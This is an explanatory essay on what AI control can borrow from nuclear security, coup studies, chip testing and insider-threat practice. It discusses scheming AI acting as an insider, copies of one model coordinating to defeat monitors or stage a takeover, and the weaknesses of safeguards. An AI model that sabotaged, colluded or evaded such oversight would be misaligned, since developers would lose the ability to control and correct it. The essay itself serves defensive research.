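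Safety cases leave open how strong an opponent a safeguard should withstand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission specifies this in a design basis threat, a description of the attackers that a nuclear plant has to be ready for. Shlegeris quotes the version for sabotage, which includes well-trained attackers who are "willing to kill or be killed", carry automatic weapons and explosives, and may enter at several points at once. They may have help from an employee, who might only pass on information or might disable alarms and join the fighting. Plants must also prepare for vehicle bombs on land and water, and for cyberattacks.

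Shlegeris wanted to know whether a plant has to withstand ten attackers or a thousand, but he believes that figure is classified.

The regulator tests plants with force-on-force inspections, which take several days over two visits. Specialists first use a model of the site to talk through a series of attacks, considering how many guards there are and where they stand. They use what they learn to plan several commando-style raids. A mock attack force then tries to reach and pretend to destroy enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel, while the plant's guards try to stop it.

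An AI developer could borrow the idea of specifying the opponent in advance by writing down what it assumes its AI can do and how many copies might work together. It could then red-team its safeguards against that description, which would make a claim that they are sufficient much easier to check. But the description would need frequent revision as models improved. A company that uses copies of the suspect AI as guards also couldn't assume that most of its guards are loyal, as a nuclear plant can.

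Shlegeris guesses that physical security will not be a very useful analogy because it lacks a general methodology that AI developers could adopt. On this point he seems to have been too pessimistic. Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, has long taught a general method for evaluating the protection of a site. It estimates effectiveness against a given attack by multiplying two probabilities:

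effectiveness = probability of interrupting the attack × probability of defeating the attackers once interrupted

If guards would arrive in time in 90% of attacks and win 70% of the resulting fights, the effectiveness is 63%. How often they arrive in time depends on when they find out about the attack. Suppose they need four minutes to arrive, and an intruder needs six minutes to get from the outer fence to the reactor's controls. A sensor on the fence gives the guards enough time, but a sensor on the last door, with one minute of the intruder's work remaining, does not, even if it never misses anyone. An analyst repeats the calculation for different routes into the site, because an intruder can avoid a strong defence on one route by taking a weaker one.

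The same reasoning applies to an AI company. Interruption would mean noticing a harmful act and responding before it was complete, and defeat would mean stopping it. A company that reads its logs once a week has almost no chance of interrupting an act that takes an hour. It could improve its odds by detecting the act sooner, responding faster or making risky actions wait for approval.

The numbers would be much harder to obtain for AI. Security staff can time a person cutting through a door, and the next intruder will probably take about as long, but a new AI may work far faster than the last one. Some harm, such as a subtle flaw in the next model's training, may also have no clear moment at which it is complete. Sandia's formula is a useful way to organise an evaluation, but developers would still have to find evidence for both probabilities.

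### Conquest and coups

Shlegeris's reading on power addresses the broader question of when one group can control another that is very different from it. He particularly appreciated the point in Azar Gat's history of war that herding peoples such as the Mongols, the Huns and the Scythians regularly conquered far more productive societies. (Shlegeris also names the Manchus, although historians usually describe them as farmers and hunters more than herders.) Rich societies have only relatively recently been able to turn their wealth reliably into military superiority.

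If this is right, the AI systems' share of the economy may be a poor measure of the risk of AI takeover. People could own nearly all of the world's wealth and still be vulnerable to an opponent with an advantage in the kind of conflict that took place. But the history doesn't show that AI systems would have such an advantage, and the more recent pattern, in which wealth usually brings military power, may be the better guide.

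Shlegeris's favourite book on coups is Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power*. Singh, a political scientist, argues that a coup is mainly a problem of coordination. Most officers want to be on the winning side and to avoid a war within the army, so each tries to guess what the others will do. Plotters can win with few troops if they convince everyone else that they have already won, which is why they often seize a radio or television station and announce their victory.

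A government gets some protection because plotters can't be sure who will join them, and asking the wrong colleague is dangerous. Copies of a single AI may be able to predict each other much better than officers can, so measures that work by keeping conspirators uncertain might do little against them. This helps explain why Shlegeris found so few specific techniques here.

Rulers also take precautions against coups, a practice political scientists call coup-proofing. They promote officers for loyalty instead of skill, divide their forces into rival units that watch each other, and discourage commanders from working closely together. A coup-proofed army is less likely to overthrow its ruler but tends to fight badly. Shlegeris points to research on this trade-off. AI developers face a similar trade-off, since the restrictions that make an AI safer also make it less useful.

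Keeping rival military units is the closest this literature comes to a technique that an AI developer could copy. Rival units protect a ruler because their commanders have different goals and each would lose if the other took power. Dividing work among several copies of one AI would create separate units without that rivalry. A model from another company might be a better monitor, if its goals really were different.

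## What did readers add, and what has borrowing from other fields produced?

Shlegeris listed six fields he happened to have read about, and readers on LessWrong soon suggested others. The site's moderators "curated" the post, or featured it for a wider audience. The moderator who chose it had not thought much about most of these fields, had never seen them collected in one place, and saw the list as pointing to work that still needed doing.

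One reader asked in disbelief whether nobody in the community had published such a list. If nobody had, the reader said, someone should go through the US government's best-practice documents and work out what each implies for AI policy. The reader's examples were the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents at chemical plants, and the NISPOM, the Defense Department's manual on how contractors must protect classified information.

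The reply was that most of the people working on the problem were "ragtag nerds in their off-hours", so nobody should assume that someone had already done the obvious things. Earlier lists served AI policy or alignment research, which tries to give AI systems the right goals. Shlegeris's list was more relevant to controlling AI in a world where many misaligned systems work alongside people for years. An overview by the researcher Critch also judges fields by how much they might reduce the risk to humanity's survival, but unlike Shlegeris's list, it covers only areas of AI research.

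### A chip engineer's parallels and a warning

A commenter who used to work in computer hardware proposed chip design as a seventh field and saw four parallels with AI. Chips are expensive to manufacture and the decisive test comes afterwards, just as an advanced AI becomes risky when people use it after training. Chip companies therefore test their designs heavily before manufacturing, and a typical team has more testers than designers. They buy testing tools from other companies, whose competition has helped standardise the methods. The commenter hoped that outside evaluators such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute would do the same for AI. Engineers also use existing chips to design the next ones, and developers could similarly use existing AI to test its successors.

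The parallels about staffing and outside testers are the most useful because they concern how companies organise their work, so a company could copy them whatever its AI is like. The other two are weaker because chips have no goals. A flawed chip does not behave better during testing to get itself manufactured, and an old processor does not hide a new one's faults, as a misaligned AI testing its successor could. Chip design therefore has the same limitation as safety engineering.

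Another commenter praised the post but wanted any detailed discussion of control to carry a warning that control is a stopgap and no substitute for alignment. They expected control to fail unexpectedly as AI systems became capable of more harm, and to cause resentment among people. They still favoured working through control schemes in public, since people would use them anyway. One commenter thought control research could either buy time to solve the underlying problem or hide the problem until it was too late, but would not predict which.

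The warning applies to all six fields, because none of them deals with an opponent whose abilities grow as fast as AI's. A bank, for example, can rely on second signatures for decades without making its tellers more honest, because next year's tellers will be about as capable as this year's.

### Karnofsky's case studies

The research one reader wanted on other industries' rules already partly existed. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, advertised for short case studies of voluntary and legally required standards that protect the public. He offered to fund up to 50 hours of work per study at $75 an hour or more.

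Karnofsky thought that standards usually take a long time to develop and that there might not be that much time with AI. He was most interested in high-stakes industries where inspectors have to think creatively rather than just follow a checklist. He also wanted examples of failures, and suggested several including bond credit ratings, where agencies misjudged the risk and led supposedly cautious institutions to take on too much of it.

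A commenter on his advertisement pointed out that in some industries nearly everyone agrees on what counts as safe, but nobody knows how to verify that a sufficiently powerful AI is safe, and experts disagree about what evidence would be enough. A member of the committee writing standards for the EU's AI Act replied that a standard can still work despite such disagreement. If the experts can't agree on any way to show that a product is safe enough, the standard offers no way for that product to comply. Such a standard puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a safety case does, although the Act gives companies some other routes to the market.

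Karnofsky (2024) released the project's results on 20 June, nearly eight weeks before Shlegeris's post, in *Case studies on social-welfare-based standards in various industries*. It had produced several dozen studies, which he called informative and helpful. He had hoped to write up his reflections after reading them all, but it had taken so long that he published only a spreadsheet of links to the studies he had permission to share.

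The spreadsheet includes Moritz von Knebel's studies on chemical plant security, aviation standards, international nuclear inspections and methods for estimating the probability of accidents. A commenter under Shlegeris's post thought these studies were still unpublished, until someone else pointed out that they were available. The project gave researchers plenty of material but left most of the comparison with AI to them, whereas Shlegeris's post makes that comparison with far less detail about each industry.

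### The PIBBSS fellowship

Another way to borrow from a field is to recruit people who work in it. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) runs a summer fellowship that pairs researchers from fields that study complex and intelligent behaviour with mentors in AI alignment. Most fellows have a PhD or more experience. The 2024 programme ran for three months in London, and its twelve participants included a mathematician from the University of Toronto and a journalist.

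Some fellows brought an idea with them. Aron Vallinder used cultural evolution, the study of how behaviour spreads and changes in a group, to investigate cooperation among language models, and a conference accepted a short version of his work. Others mainly brought their training. Matthew Clarke came from biomedical research and studied sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. He found that these features do not occur independently, which challenged a basic assumption about how sparse autoencoders behave.

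Six of the eight mentors who rated the outcomes gave them at least 7 out of 10. This is only mild evidence of success, because the mentors were judging projects they had supervised, and PIBBSS published the ratings while seeking new applicants and funding. It was fairly open about the programme's faults, reporting that fellows needed more technical help with experiments and more support afterwards, and that the organisers wanted a better balance of research directions, which they called the programme's usual strength.

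PIBBSS also counts career changes among its results, and these may outlast any single project. It thinks the Toronto mathematician might not otherwise have moved into the research that suited him. But most of the fellows' projects were about understanding AI systems, and few would help a company decide what its AI should have access to.

### Personnel security

*I'm Sorry Dave* deals directly with Shlegeris's favourite analogy. Paul Martin, a former head of the British government's protective security agency, wrote it with Sarah Mercer of the Alan Turing Institute. They complain that most security staff aren't thinking about AI and most AI experts aren't thinking about insiders.

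The paper divides personnel security into measures taken before an organisation trusts someone, measures taken afterwards, and foundations such as governance and workplace culture. Before hiring, an employer may check a person's identity, criminal record, work history and debts. Martin and Mercer admit that none of these checks applies directly to AI, so they look for substitutes. A model card, in which a developer describes a model and its test results, could serve as a CV. The AI Security Institute or a similar body could keep a record of models' wrongdoing. A model trained on corrupt data might deserve suspicion, much as an applicant with criminal friends would.

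These substitutes would help a hospital or bank choosing between established models. They would help much less with internal deployment, because a new model has no earlier users and no track record, and any reference would come from the company itself.

Measures for people who already have access transfer better to AI. An organisation can watch for unusual behaviour by an AI much as it does for employees, and colleagues can report concerns. According to the paper, most known human insiders became a threat after they joined, so even perfect vetting would miss them. An AI could also change after deployment because of new data, altered instructions or outside interference. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different companies check each other's work, which might reduce the problem of AI reviewers sharing a motive.

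The paper is less convincing on scheming. It argues that misleading answers from language models are not a sign of scheming, because the models lack consciousness. Earlier in 2025, the same two authors wrote in their RUSI commentary that researchers had found some existing models capable of scheming. AI control doesn't depend on whether models are conscious, because an AI that deletes a company's files does the same damage whether or not it is aware of anything.

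Martin and Mercer call the evidence on both human and AI insiders "flimsy". They also made the similar remark in the RUSI commentary, so it is not independent confirmation. Their judgement still carries some weight because Martin used to run an agency that advised others on these practices.

A more recent paper, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), uses British guidance on insiders to check a safety case for an AI at a company called RobotCorp. The safety case was written as a research exercise, and the guidance came from the agency that succeeded Martin's. Both treated sabotage as a central risk, but the safety case left out many of the ways an AI could interact with the people around it, such as manipulating employees, teaching a malicious employee new skills, or giving an outsider access to the company's systems. In a real project,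 according to the paper, these omissions might mean that the analysts had focused on the wrong risks.

The borrowed guidance thus exposed specific gaps in one argument. This is a modest use of the insider-threat field for evaluation, where Shlegeris considers it weak. Such guidance can show what a safety case omits, but not whether the safeguards are strong enough.

### AI inside the government

The organisation in *I'm Sorry Dave* could be any employer. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) applies the same comparison to the US government, which now runs AI models on classified military networks. The military's general AI platform has more than 1.3 million users. Most of the government's rules on insider threats define an insider as a person, so they may not cover AI. Apollo Research, the AI evaluation group where most of the memo's authors work, lists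 the NISPOM among these rules. The LessWrong reader had wanted someone to study that manual two years earlier.

The government's definition of insider threats includes harm that people do "unwittingly", so it is broader than Shlegeris's topic. When a LessWrong reader asked him about a military AI that misinterprets an order, another commenter replied that the post was probably only about AI that in some sense wants to take over, and that people could probably reverse a mistaken order before it did too much damage. A government can't ignore mistakes as easily, because nobody can take back a secret that an AI has leaked by accident.

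Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models adversarially in conditions that resemble their actual jobs, monitoring them continuously, and adding control measures in case both fail. They also want the government to define in advance which behaviour would cause a model to lose its access. They acknowledge that a model that misbehaves in artificial tests won't necessarily misbehave in use.

Two of their claims go too far. They call the risk from AI insiders "functionally indistinguishable" from that of human insiders, but a thousand copies of one model require different safeguards from a thousand employees. They also write that the United States has dealt "successfully" with human insiders, although their examples include Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official who passed counterintelligence to an adversary, and Edward Snowden.

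### What a former FBI agent would carry over

Steve Kelly, who joined the FBI at the end of 2001 and worked mainly on cybersecurity, was more cautious about the US government's record of stopping insiders. In *Control & Computer Security*, an onstage conversation with Shlegeris, he said he didn't think anybody knew whether the government was good at it. Four million people hold security clearances and few incidents reach the news, but he asked how success would be measured. His answer supports Shlegeris's low opinion of evaluation in the field.

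Kelly divides the work into what an organisation does before, during and after an incident. Vetting comes first, and for a security clearance it can go back to the age of 18 and include interviews with neighbours. A high-risk organisation then has to assume that its vetting has failed, so it limits what each person can access and has a small team look for insiders who may already be there. The US government began requiring such teams across its agencies after Chelsea Manning's leak to WikiLeaks, and Snowden's more damaging leak came while that change was still under way.

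Kelly thinks this team should be somewhat independent of the ordinary security department, for the same reason companies separate auditors from the people they audit. An AI company could copy this without new technology by ensuring that the staff who look for signs of scheming don't report to the managers who want to release the model.

He also asked what AI companies plan to do after a loss of control, since safeguards eventually fail. The FBI's experience helps only partly here. Before arresting Hanssen, the bureau moved him to a job without access to sensitive information, but as Shlegeris pointed out, a company that no longer trusts any copy of its AI can't easily dismiss them all at once. Unlike an employer with one suspect, the company would need a plan for working without them.

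The expense and inconvenience of security are another obstacle. Snowden obtained colleagues' passwords by saying he needed them for his job, and Shlegeris suggested that real spies are harder to notice when honest employees are constantly pushing for more access. Kelly replied, to laughter, that employees aren't supposed to do that, and said additional login checks would now defeat Snowden's trick. But he also described going into a secure office every day of the pandemic, without his phone. He said taxpayers pay for such inconvenience in government, while a startup may have no money for security at all.

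### Testing a borrowed recommendation

One person replied to the reader who wanted someone to study the government's documents. They suggested asking whether each recommendation makes sense in its original field, and then whether it makes sense for AI.

The evidence for personality screening is weak for both people and AI models. Martin and Mercer report that traits such as narcissism are associated with only a slightly higher risk of insider behaviour in people, and that research on the personalities of AI models has had patchy results. Checking for debts makes sense for a bank teller, who might steal to repay them, but has no direct equivalent for an AI.

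Sting operations show why the reasons behind each answer matter. Kelly said it would be highly unusual to tempt a randomly chosen employee to sell secrets, because a sting is expensive and investigators need grounds for suspicion first, partly to avoid entrapping someone who would otherwise have done nothing wrong. Neither objection would stop a developer from testing its AI. Kelly noted that an AI model has no constitutional rights, and Shlegeris added that a developer can spread the cost of a test over the enormous amount of work that one model does. A reviewer might miss this by rejecting random stings as bad practice without asking the second question.
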